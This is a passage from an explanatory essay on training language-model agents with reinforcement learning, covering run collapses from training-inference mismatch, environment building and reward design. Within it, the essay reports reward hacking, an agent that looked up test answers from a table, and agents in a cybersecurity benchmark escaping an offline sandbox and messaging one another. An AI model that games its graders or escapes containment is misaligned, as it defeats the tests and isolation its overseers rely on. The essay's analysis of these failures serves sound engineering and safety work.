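- *Few practitioners.* When the United States had about fifty good weapons designers, nearly all of them worked in two laboratories. For agents, one would want to know how many people have taken a large run from start to finish, and whether a newcomer can learn from them without joining the same employer.

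## Keeping a training run stable

A reinforcement-learning run can improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of its gains within a few dozen. Engineers call this a collapse. The average reward drops, the updates to the weights often grow suddenly, and the agent may stop writing commands that the environment can read. A collapse wastes the computing time already spent, and the reward curve doesn't show what caused it. The learning rate might be too high, the model might have learned to exploit a flaw in the grader, or the software might contain a bug.

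Since the summer of 2025, researchers have traced a number of collapses to a mismatch that the GRPO formula doesn't show. The formula has one symbol, $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$, for the probability that the old model gave to a token, but in most training systems two programs compute that probability and get different results.

### Two probabilities for one token

One program generates the rollouts, and its designers built it for speed. vLLM and SGLang are common choices. The other program, often FSDP or Megatron, computes the updates. Both load the same weights, so with exact arithmetic they would agree. The training-inference mismatch of a token $a_t$ that follows the text $s_t$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

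$$\delta_t=\log\pi_{train}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{gen}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_{train}$ and $\pi_{gen}$ are the probabilities that the training program and the generating program assign to the token. A mismatch of 0 means the two programs agree, and a mismatch of 0.1 means the training program makes the token about 10% more likely than the generating program does.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was working on a competition maths problem. The generating program continued "The problem states" with "that". With the same weights and text, the training program gave its highest probability, about 56%, to a colon and a line break. Differences this large are rare. In one of the paper's training runs, the average mismatch was small in every batch,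 but the largest in a batch could be close to 1, a factor of 2.7.

### Where the differences come from

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If a machine keeps three significant figures, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. The two programs use different kernels, the routines that carry out a model's arithmetic, and these add numbers in different orders.

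Using the same kernels on both sides doesn't fully solve the problem, because some kernels divide the work according to how many texts the processor is handling at once, which changes the order of the additions again. The probability of a token in one rollout can therefore depend on how many other rollouts the machine is generating.

Engineers often round more coarsely on purpose, because generating text is faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that the mismatch between 8-bit generation and 16-bit training grew with the size of the model, at least for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change the router's choice, and the rest of the calculation then passes through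 a different part of the model.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the differences between the two programs. In an ordinary model, they stayed close to zero, as expected from rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also close to zero, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

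Other causes are closer to bookkeeping errors. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several, with fixes. If the system converts a rollout to plain text and back, it may split the text into different tokens, so the training program scores tokens that the model never produced. Passing on the token IDs instead prevents this. The generating program may also restrict the model to its most likely tokens and then report probabilities that ignore the restriction.

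When an agent's rollout grows long, the system often cuts or summarises the early part before the model writes its next action. *RTPO* (2026) describes training that still computes each token's probability as if the model had seen the whole history. The gap between these probabilities and the ones the model sampled from widens in later turns, because more of the history is missing from what the model saw.

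Many systems also keep generating rollouts during training, so the rollouts come from weights that are several updates old. The recorded probabilities then differ from those the current weights would give. Large agentic runs usually have this problem as well as training-inference mismatch, in which two programs get different probabilities from the same weights.

### How small errors add up

A reader might expect errors of a percent or two to average out. They partly do, but a rollout contains a great many tokens. Suppose each token's mismatch is an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The log-probability of a whole rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the standard deviation of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. For 100 tokens it is 0.2, a factor of about 1.2. For 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a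 coding agent, it is

$$0.02\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=2,\qquad e^{2}\approx 7.4$$

The probabilities the two programs compute then differ by only 2% for a typical token, but typically by a factor of about 7 for the whole rollout.

Real errors can be worse because they are not always independent. When Li, Zhou and Lan generated rollouts with 8-bit numbers, they measured a mismatch of about 0.02 per token, which accumulated over long answers to 8.9, a factor of more than 7,000. But once they applied a suitable correction, training on those rollouts went as well as training without a mismatch, so a large mismatch over a whole rollout doesn't prove that a run will fail.

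Theory also can't settle whether the mismatch breaks training, so researchers had to find out by experiment. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the error in the training formula's estimate of progress could be. For answers of 4,096 tokens and a tiny difference at each token, the classical result guarantees only that the error is below 1,677, on a scale where the highest possible reward is 1. Their own result lowers the limit to 4.1, which is still more than the highest reward. These are worst cases, and the error in a real run may be far smaller.

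### Four failed runs at ByteDance

On 5 August 2025 Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) published an online note about the gap between the two programs and a simple correction for it. Six weeks later Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described running into the same problem at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, in *When Speed Kills Stability*.

The ByteDance engineers used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to solve problems over several turns with a tool. Each step used 1,024 rollouts, 16 for each of 64 tasks. Some runs made one update from all the rollouts, and others split them into groups of 256 and made several updates. The four failed runs they published all learned steadily at first. Then the gradient norm, which measures the size of the proposed change to the weights, exploded and the model was ruined.

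The engineers tried the standard fixes, and none worked. Runs with a single update per step had failed too. In those runs, the model generating the rollouts had the same weights as the model being trained, so the failures couldn't have come from how the algorithm handled drift between them. From this, the engineers concluded that the fault was probably in the software that ran the model, not in the algorithm.

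The reasoning takes two sentences to explain, but it depended on knowing which kind of run should be safe and on having tried both kinds. It also left open whether the mismatch, which grows while a run collapses, causes the collapse or is a symptom of it. The engineers have since revised their post, limited its claims to the runs that support them and corrected several derivations. A firmer answer required removing the mismatch and leaving everything else unchanged.

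### A run without any mismatch

VeXact, a program used in the paper with the "The problem states" example, does this. It generates rollouts with the same model code and kernels as the training program, and the kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. The two programs then compute probabilities that are identical to the last bit.

The first comparison of VeXact with vLLM used REINFORCE, an old and simple algorithm that makes one update from each batch and has no clipping that might hide the effect. One of the models, a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, was trained on maths problems using 64 processors. With vLLM, the run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on separate test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the run kept improving and reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on the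 test problems. The runs differed only in the program that generated the rollouts, so the mismatch alone was enough to cause the collapse.

The second set of experiments used GRPO on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With four updates per batch, an engineer must choose which program supplies the old probability in the ratio $\rho$, a choice the formula doesn't show. The experiments tested two options. In *recomputation*, the training program calculates the probability again. In *bypass*, it uses the value that the generating program had when it generated the token.

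- With VeXact, the two options are the same, and the training reward stayed around 0.93.
- With vLLM and recomputation, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. It recovered somewhat, dropped again after step 1,610 and was close to zero by about step 1,665.
- With vLLM and bypass, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely.

With recomputation, the numbers engineers usually watch didn't provide an early warning. Two standard estimates of how far the model had moved from its old version stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was falling. These estimates compare the training program's new probabilities with its own old ones, so they don't detect a disagreement with the generating program. The gradient norm jumped, but only later. With bypass, the two estimates rose noticeably.

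The recomputation runs were damaged by a bias, because the mismatch distorted the contribution of tokens in below-average rollouts more than that of tokens in above-average ones, and the distortion built up from step to step. Bypass failed because each update improved the model as the training program computes it, but some of the improvement vanished when the generating program ran the new weights. The researchers checked this by comparing token probabilities before and after each of the first ten updates. In 17.3% of cases the probability had moved the wrong way, for example up for a token in a below-average rollout, compared with no cases with VeXact.

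These experiments are the best evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse by itself. The researchers repeated the GRPO comparison with other random seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model, and VeXact was more stable each time. But all the tasks were maths problems, without the long sequences of tool calls that agents make, and the models were small by current standards.

### Correcting the update

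Fixed-order kernels are slower, so most teams accept some mismatch and try to correct for it. The standard tool is importance sampling. If the generating program wrote a certain token twice as often as the training program would have, each occurrence should count half as much. The weight that achieves this is

$$k_t=\frac{\pi_{train}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{gen}(a_t\mid s_t)}=e^{\delta_t}$$

and training multiplies each token's contribution to the update by $k_t$. On average this is exactly right for the token, but it can be very noisy. If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.1, that one token counts a hundred times. Yu and colleagues calculated the possible noise for a trained mixture-of-experts model, and their upper limit was more than twenty times higher with the exact correction than with no correction at all.

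Truncated importance sampling, the method that Yao and colleagues proposed, puts a ceiling $C$ on the weight:

$$w_t=\min(k_t,\;C)$$

With $C=2$, a common choice, the token in the example counts twice instead of a hundred times. This makes the update slightly biased but much less noisy. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a later version of the note, reported that training stayed stable even when the generating program used less precise numbers to save time.

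GRPO's own clipping does not do this job, because the formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values. Suppose a token belongs to a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.58, as in the leap-day example, and a numerical error makes its ratio 5. The unclipped value is −2.9 and the clipped one is −0.70, so the formula uses −2.9. The rule makes sense when the ratio is large because the model has drifted towards bad behaviour. Training should then push back strongly, but a rounding error triggers the same push. In the experiments of Li, Liu and colleagues, clipping made the instability worse.

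Their remedy is sequence masking, which drops a whole rollout from the update if the two sets of probabilities differ too much anywhere in it:

$$M=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_t D_t\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$D_t$ measures how much the two probability distributions differ at token $t$, $\tau$ is a threshold, and training multiplies the rollout's contribution by $M$. A variant uses the average of $D_t$ instead of the maximum. On maths problems, a maximum of 0.05 or an average of 0.001 kept training stable. Limits twice as high failed on their own but worked together. The maximum catches isolated extreme tokens, and the average catches many small differences.

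The mask discards long rollouts more often than short ones. Suppose each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the limit. The mask then discards about 1% of rollouts with 1,000 tokens and about 63% of rollouts with 100,000 tokens. Long rollouts teach an agent to work for hours, so a careless threshold removes the most valuable data.

Truncating token by token avoids that problem but introduces bias, because correcting each token separately ignores how an early difference changes all the text after it. Li and Liu (2025), two of the ByteDance engineers, showed that this bias can grow with the square of the rollout's length. They also showed that correcting the rollout as a whole removes the bias, but the noise can then grow exponentially with length. When the VeXact researchers combined the two methods, truncation at 2 with a mask for whole rollouts followed the mismatch-free run most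 closely.

### One correction does not fit every cause

Li, Zhou and Lan tested the common corrections against two separate causes of mismatch, rounding and old weights. They trained a small Qwen3 model on an arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps and repeated each run three times. In one set-up the generating program used 8-bit numbers. In the other it kept the original weights for all 40 steps, which is an extreme case. Besides importance sampling, they tried score centring, a 2026 method by Martin Marek and Max Ryabinin. When the generating and training programs agree, the pushes on the possible next tokens cancel out on average. A mismatch leaves a remainder, which score centring subtracts.

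| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit rollouts (%) | Accuracy with old weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training without rounding or old weights. Score centring fully repaired the damage from rounding but was the least effective of the corrections for old weights.

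The researchers attribute this to how the two errors behave. The rounding error stayed about the same size throughout, so it gave each update roughly the same small push in the wrong direction, and centring removes most of it. The error from old weights grows with every update, because the updates move the model away from the weights that generated the rollouts. Any bias the correction leaves makes the next update worse, which increases the next error. Importance sampling interrupts this cycle only while the importance weights on the tokens stay fairly even. On a slightly larger model it stopped working after 11 steps, so the researchers refreshed the generating program's weights at that point.

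An engineer therefore needs to know where the mismatch comes from before choosing a correction. To separate the two causes, the training program runs the old weights once more. Any difference between its output and the generating program's comes from rounding.

### The learning rate as the culprit

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on the ByteDance post, argue in *Beyond Precision* that the field has been trying to fix the wrong problem. When they trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on maths problems, it collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. They tried several of the recommended corrections, and only truncated importance sampling on individual tokens prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it, but the model then collapsed more completely than it had without any correction.

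The gradient norm had also been rising, though updates should shrink as a model masters its training problems and has less left to learn. The researchers took the rise to mean that noise was starting to dominate the updates, so they cut the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$. The mismatch then stayed low. Smaller updates should not have helped if limited precision were the only cause. The researchers hypothesize that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where small rounding errors have large effects.

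A low learning rate from the start would waste the early steps, when training is safe and progress is quick. The researchers therefore looked for a sign of when to lower it and found one in the length of the model's answers, which tripled from about 1,000 tokens within a few steps, long before the collapse. They multiply the step at which this jump happens by 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, down to a tenth of its original value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump came near step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps worked, but halving every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. For a model twice the size, the jump came near step 90, and halving every 160 steps worked better than every 100 or 204.

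The rule is easy to apply, but the factor of 1.8 comes from two models of the same family on the same data. There is no reason to expect it to hold for a coding agent, whose rollouts get longer from other causes, such as learning to run more tests.

The learning-rate result and the VeXact result are compatible. The VeXact runs show that removing the mismatch can keep a run healthy at a learning rate where it would otherwise collapse. *Beyond Precision* shows that a run with a mismatch can stay healthy if the updates are small enough. The mismatch and the size of the updates seem to cause damage in combination, so reducing either can help. Li, Zhou and Lan found that the rounding error stays constant, which seems to contradict this, but they deliberately stopped after 40 steps, before anything had collapsed, so they could not have seen a late rise.

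### Comparing the design choices

Most of these experiments involved maths problems with a single answer. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act over many turns, doing household chores described in text (ALFWorld), shopping on a simulated website, solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and using a tool to do maths. They first built a stable starting point by training the model on its own best attempts, penalising badly formatted commands and limiting drift from the original model. On ALFWorld, training on the best attempts raised the success rate by almost 21 percentage points, and limiting drift added 18. They then varied one element of the method at a time, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

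How the algorithm clips the ratio mattered most. GRPO, which clips each token, completed 62% of the ALFWorld tasks. GSPO, which clips the average ratio of a whole rollout, completed 79%. Two newer methods, CISPO and SAPO, let tokens outside the limits keep influencing the update. Both learned faster than GRPO at first, but they collapsed around step 130 and finished at 54% and 25%, respectively.

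The researchers looked at which rollouts were responsible and found that they were mostly failed ones that the updated model had already become much less likely to produce. Training kept pushing down something that was already low. They therefore used a version of the mask that removes only these:

$$M_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat A_i\ge 0 \ \text{ or } \ \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

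where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. A rollout stays in the update if it scored at least as well as the group's average, or if the model has not yet moved far from it. The researchers compared this mask with two more familiar remedies, and the table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks completed.

| Remedy | CISPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25 |
| Stronger limit on drift | 38 | 48 |
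| Larger batch for each update | 22 | 64 |
| Mask for failed rollouts | 79 | 77 |

The two familiar remedies helped SAPO and harmed CISPO. An engineer who had learned from SAPO that larger batches stabilize a run would have made CISPO much worse by using them.

The seemingly trivial choice of how to average over tokens also had a large effect. The GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each rollout first and then over the rollouts, so each token in a short rollout counts more than one in a long rollout. Wang and colleagues normally averaged over all tokens at once. When they switched to the GRPO formula's method, success on ALFWorld rose from 62% to 73%, but the score on one set of competition maths problems fell from 50 to 28. They suggest this is because the maths answers vary much more in length.

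*ARLArena* shows that the sensitivity extends beyond maths problems. It doesn't separate numerical mismatch from other sources of instability, so its results don't show how many of the collapses were due to rounding. Testing small models in this way takes little compute, but the best settings may change with model size.

Researchers had met this pattern before language models. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method from which GRPO descends, with an older method called TRPO. PPO's standard code contained adjustments that the original paper treated as minor or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during the run. Engstrom and colleagues tested these separately and found that they accounted for most of the improvement over TRPO, which people had generally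 credited to PPO's clipped objective. Anyone who had implemented only the published equation would therefore have missed most of the benefit without knowing why.

### What engineers can now look up

Much of this know-how became easy to pass on once somebody had found the cause. An engineer who knows about the mismatch can record both log-probabilities and compare them. Passing token IDs instead of text takes a single instruction, and once that is in the software nobody has to remember it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* now has a section on truncated importance sampling, which explains that a second limit in the usual code, on the logarithm of the ratio, only prevents numerical overflow and is not the truncation itself. verl, a widely used framework, documents the corrections with their mathematics, and other frameworks added them within weeks of the ByteDance post.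 This knowledge was relational in Collins's terms, since a reader can now learn in an afternoon what the ByteDance engineers learned through several failed runs.

The thresholds are harder to look up. The VeXact paper takes its thresholds from earlier papers and describes the usual way of setting them as largely ad hoc. Swift, another framework, includes a mask for failed rollouts, but it is turned off by default and users have to choose the threshold themselves. A threshold that is too loose lets the collapse happen, and one that is too strict discards long rollouts. The right value depends on the model, the number format and the length of the task, so a threshold copied from a maths run may not suit a coding agent.

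Diagnosis still takes judgement. When the reward drops at step 300, the cause could be the mismatch, old weights, the learning rate or the grader, and the usual warning signals may be flat. Each possible cause calls for a different experiment, and the order in which an engineer tries them affects how much computing time the search uses. Engineers who have seen many runs fail probably choose a better order.

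Engineers can check this judgement cheaply, unlike that of the weapons designers. They can replace the generating program with one that has no mismatch and see whether the mismatch is to blame. The GRPO experiments with VeXact needed one server with eight processors, which a university or a small company can rent. The mixture-of-experts experiment needed eight such servers. A follower with a modest budget can therefore experiment on small models to learn what the published papers leave out.

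Followers can't be sure that what they learn this way holds for much larger models. Rounding errors grow with the size of a mixture-of-experts model, and frontier agents have far longer rollouts than those in any of these tests. DeepSeek used a version of the ByteDance mask in its V3.2 model, so at least one correction has worked at a large scale. But a team training a model that large can afford only a few failed runs while it finds the right thresholds.

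## Building environments and designing rewards

A training run that never collapses can still teach a model the wrong thing, because training strengthens whatever the grader rewards. Preventing this requires ordinary software skills, such as getting an old project to run again, and knowing how to decide what counts as a correct answer. The leap-day repair is a good example because most public environments for coding agents come from similar bug fixes.

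### Choosing the task

A builder usually starts from GitHub, a website where programmers store projects with their full history. The builder finds a bug fix that came with new tests and restores the project to its state just before the fix. The bug report becomes the task, and the new tests become the grader. The programmer's own repair, called the reference fix, shows that the task can be solved.

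Many bug fixes have no written report, which limits the supply of training tasks. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the missing reports from the code changes. At first the reports were too generic to be useful, so the team also gave the model the failing tests and their output, which human reports often include. Training on 400 recorded attempts from these tasks gave almost the same score as training on 400 from tasks with human reports (27.8% and 28.0%). The method produced 8,135 tasks, or 4,578 after the team removed projects that also appear in SWE-bench, the standard benchmark of real bug repairs.

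The R2E-Gym filter is easy to copy because it consists of numerical limits, such as keeping a change only if it touches at most five files and 100 lines outside the tests. These limits exclude messy changes, but the changes that remain are small repairs. A model could master all of them and still be poor at a large redesign, even though its reward curve looked healthy throughout training.

The right difficulty for a task is hard to set by rule because it depends on the model and changes as the model learns. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an industry analysis, reports that the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of training. Each pair had to be hard but within the model's ability, and finding such pairs took repeated trials.

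### Rebuilding the dependencies

A project from 2019 needs the software it depends on as it was in 2019, but the project's files often don't record which versions worked. R2E-Gym's installation script for the data-analysis library pandas tries Python 3.7, 3.8 and 3.10 in turn, each with its own set of package versions, and stops at the first combination that runs. Jain and colleagues described this work as semi-manual and hard to scale.

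Other teams had similar trouble. For *SWE-Compass* (2025), automatic builds succeeded about 2% of the time. Thirty expert annotators then read the error logs and fixed what they could, raising the share of usable projects to about 8% and producing some 4,000 working environments. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models and agent programs on 40 projects in nine programming languages, and the best combination succeeded 37.7% of the time. Larger models did not do reliably better.

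Results were better by March 2026. *RepoLaunch* (2026), which describes an agent that builds and tests projects, reports success rates of 92% on Android and 88% on embedded systems, and a cost of about $0.15 for projects that a single command can build. The projects differ too much to establish a trend, but the figures show that success rates need not stay at a few percent.

A build that fails outright does little harm, because the builder drops the task. The damage occurs when a build works but differs slightly from the original, and the difference makes a test fail whatever the agent does. Every attempt then scores zero, and the task looks difficult.

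Written rules help a great deal here. In a pilot study, the *daVinci-Env* (2026) team found that its builds kept failing because they downloaded Python over an unreliable network, and that they wasted time rebuilding parts that had not changed. It prepared prebuilt images for each Python version and kept local copies of the projects. Anyone who reads the paper can avoid both problems.

*DockSmith* (2026) attributes many of the remaining failures to undocumented assumptions about how to build a project. This is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, but the thousands of volunteers who wrote the projects hold it, so a leading AI company starts without it too. *DockSmith* trains a model to build the projects, a task suited to trial and error because a wrong guess produces an error message within minutes.

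### Isolating and resetting the sandbox

Every attempt needs its own copy of the project in the same starting state. If the reset misses a file, one attempt's repair of the date function may still be there when the next attempt begins, and the next agent earns full reward for doing nothing. In the training log this would look like success, with the reward rising while the rollouts become shorter. To catch this, the system runs the grader before each attempt and checks that the project fails.

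The sandbox also has to be closed, because an agent with internet access could download the repaired version of the project. Jain and colleagues therefore gave their agents no internet access. Closing the sandbox is harder with more capable agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A rule against network access is easy to write, and OpenAI evidently had one, but enforcing it against an agent that looks for gaps takes security engineering, much of which other industries have already documented.

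### Setting time limits

Agents sometimes start a program that never finishes, so each attempt needs limits. For each attempt they collected, Jain and colleagues allowed 90 seconds per command, ten minutes in total and at most 40 steps. Tighter limits can cut off correct but slow attempts, and the model may learn to skip slow tests, while limits that are too generous leave expensive processors idle.

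How the software records a timeout matters as much as the limit. Suppose that 40 of 100 attempts run out of time, the program drops them, and 30 of the remaining 60 succeed. The measured success rate is then 50%, when the true rate is 30%. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists this error among seven patterns of silent dropping found in an audit of 50 public code repositories for training and testing agents. Other patterns include discarding unfinished attempts and changing rewards without recording the change.

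Counting every attempt and recording why it ended prevents the misleading log, and this rule is easy to pass on. The limits themselves transfer less well. A ten-minute limit suits a small repair but would be useless for training an agent to work for a day.

### Connecting the tools

The harness is the program that reads the model's text, carries out the commands in it and returns the results. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,037 reports about four widely used agent programs. In 255 of them, the failure depended on both a particular response from the model and the way the harness handled it. The largest group, 108 reports, were silent errors, in which the agent appeared to work normally but gave a wrong result.

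In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had edited several files when the harness summarized its history. The summary omitted the edits, so the agent made a new plan as if it had just started, and no error message appeared. In a training run, the same fault would make the model fail long tasks and pass short ones, and an engineer might easily conclude that the model wasn't good enough.

These reports come from finished products, not training systems, but the harnesses do the same job in both. Two team members each spent about 150 hours sorting the reports. Once somebody has found a bug like this, a rule can prevent it, for example by requiring every summary to list the edited files, but the next bug depends on what the next model writes. Finding these bugs means reading long transcripts, and people who have read many of them probably know better where to look.

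### Checking that the task is fair

Builders normally accept a task if the grader fails the original code and passes the reference fix. This shows that the reward can be earned, but not that the instructions give enough information to earn it. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a method that alternates between building an environment and auditing it. One audit found that the description of a task in a program for psychology experiments named the wrong response keys, so nobody who followed it could finish. Another description was a click-by-click walkthrough that left the agent nothing to work out. The next round of building corrected both.

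An environment can also contain the answer to its own task. In the leap-day project, the fix might still be in the version history, or in a newer copy of the library elsewhere on the machine. The model would then learn to search for the fix, and the reward would rise quickly.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 environments and audited them every one to three days during training. They looked for leaked answers, infrastructure failures and tasks on which a constant answer scores well. Submitting the same answer to every task and checking the scores tests for the last problem in a few minutes.

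The published catalogue of tricks the model found includes lookup tables and solutions recoverable from the environment, so others can check for all of them before starting. The catalogue comes from watching a model during training, and a stronger model will probably find tricks that are not in it. Patel and AJ complain of the same problem across the field, where engineers tend to discover a flaw in an environment only after the agent has exploited it.

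### Tests, rubrics, partial credit and penalties

Once the environment works, someone has to decide what earns reward. NIST, the American standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what the designer wanted. This advice is correct but too general to act on, and the more specific rules all have exceptions.

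Tests are the usual grader for code because they take little compute and return the same result every time. They can reject correct code or accept incorrect code. A test for the leap-day bug might call a helper function by the name the original programmer chose, and so fail every correct repair that uses another name. Or it might be loose enough to pass a repair that fixes the bug for only one date.

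Work without a right answer, such as an essay or medical advice, needs a rubric, a list of criteria that another model applies. Experts usually write the rubric. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI used more than 260 physicians, according to Patel and AJ. Writing a rubric codifies a doctor's sense of a good answer in a list that anyone can copy, but the score still depends on how the judging model reads the list. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that model judges detected reward hacking very well when the cheating was unambiguous. Judges are much less reliable on fine technical points, and the software around them can also fail. *Rollout Cards* found programs that assigned a fixed score whenever they could not read the judge's reply.

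Partial credit gives a model that never fully succeeds something to learn from, but it can easily reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the date project has 20 tests, of which 19 check old behaviour and already pass, and the reward is the fraction that pass. An agent that does nothing scores 0.95. In a group of eight, two agents do nothing, and the other six try to repair the function, fail, and break one old test, which gives them 0.90. The two idle attempts then get an advantage of 1.73, the same as two successful repairs would get under pass-or-fail scoring, so the model learns not to try. This is a good reason to give reward only when all the tests pass.

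Penalties have a similar trap. Imagine an agent that solves 5% of its tasks and runs out of time on half of them, and a designer who subtracts 0.2 for each overrun. An honest attempt earns an average of

$$0.05-0.5\times0.2=-0.05$$

while an agent that gives up immediately earns 0. At a success rate of 50%, with the other half of the attempts running out of time, an honest attempt earns 0.40 and the same penalty is harmless. So the right size depends on how good the model already is.

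Patel and AJ mention a more successful case, Google's AlphaChip, a system for laying out computer chips. Its reward combined wire length with penalties for congestion and density, and engineers chose the weights of the two penalties after extensive experiments. Anyone can copy those two weights, but someone with a different chip or goal would have to repeat the experiments.

### How much reward goes to wrong answers

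Even a strict grader can reward many wrong answers if the model is usually wrong. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that the grader passes. If the grader passes every correct attempt, the share of the reward that goes to wrong answers is

$$W=\frac{f(1-p)}{p+f(1-p)}$$

If 5% of attempts are correct and a grader passes all of them along with 3% of the wrong ones, wrong answers receive $\frac{0.03\times0.95}{0.05+0.03\times0.95}$, or about 36%, of the reward. When 50% of attempts are correct, the same grader gives wrong answers only about 3%. Grader errors therefore distort the reward most early in training, when few attempts are correct.

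GRPO makes the early errors more serious because it gives the most weight to rare successes. In a group of eight with a single pass, the passing attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.73 when two pass. With the numbers above, about 48% of groups contain at least one pass. In about 30% of those, every passing attempt is wrong, so the whole update pushes the model towards a mistake.

Rejecting correct answers also raises the share. If the tests fail a fraction $m$ of the correct attempts, the first term of the denominator falls from $p$ to $(1-m)p$. If they fail half of them, the share rises from 36% to 53%.

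The formula assumes that $f$ depends only on the grader and stays fixed as the model improves. If the model learns which wrong answers the grader accepts, $f$ rises and the exposure lasts longer than in the example.

### Audits of public tasks

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of these errors. It audits SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks made from GitHub bug reports. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged the fairness of each condition that the hidden tests check. When either suspected that a condition was unfair, the models wrote an alternative repair that followed the bug report, and the researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected that repair.

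Of the 2,001 tasks that got this far, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct repairs. About half of these tests required behaviour that the bug report didn't mention, and others required an exact phrase or function name. In one task, the tests required a second feature that the report left out. During training, 30 of 40 attempts at this task did everything in the report but earned no reward, and the only attempt that earned reward did more than the report required.

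Models made these judgements, so they could all have made the same mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions without knowing the models' verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that a reader could not have known about the requirement. This sample is small, but a separate team's human labels also show errors concentrated in the tasks that the model never solves.

The tests also passed wrong repairs. On the tasks that survived the audit, 26.1% of the distinct passing repairs broke something that had worked before. The untrained model passed about half of its attempts on these tasks, and at that pass rate the worked example would predict that only about 3% of passing repairs were wrong. If the 26.1% also holds for passing attempts, the tests passed roughly one in five wrong attempts, about seven times the rate assumed in the example.

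Unlike in the example, the problem did not fade. The share of wrong repairs was between 19% and 36% whether the model passed a task once in eight attempts or every time, probably because loose tests make a task easier to pass. The team later added stricter tests to some of the tasks, and these rejected about 19% of the passing repairs throughout training.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found lower rates in two other public collections. Both consist of recorded repairs that their creators kept because they passed the tests. Rajan ran each repair beside the reference fix and had a model review any difference on a case described in the bug report. This process flagged as wrong 6.9% of the 873 repairs from SWE-smith and 5.4% of the 485 from R2E-Gym. Some of these look like deliberate cheating, including one that recognised the random numbers used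 in the test and looked up the answers in a table.

Rajan's method counts only errors on cases in the bug report, while Zhang and colleagues count damage to anything else in the program, so their rates are not directly comparable. Both report that wrong repairs in these collections often receive a reward of 1. Deliberately trying to cheat the tests can also expose weaknesses that ordinary attempts miss. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write repairs that pass without solving the problem, it succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked version of the benchmark. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%.

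### What faulty rewards do to training

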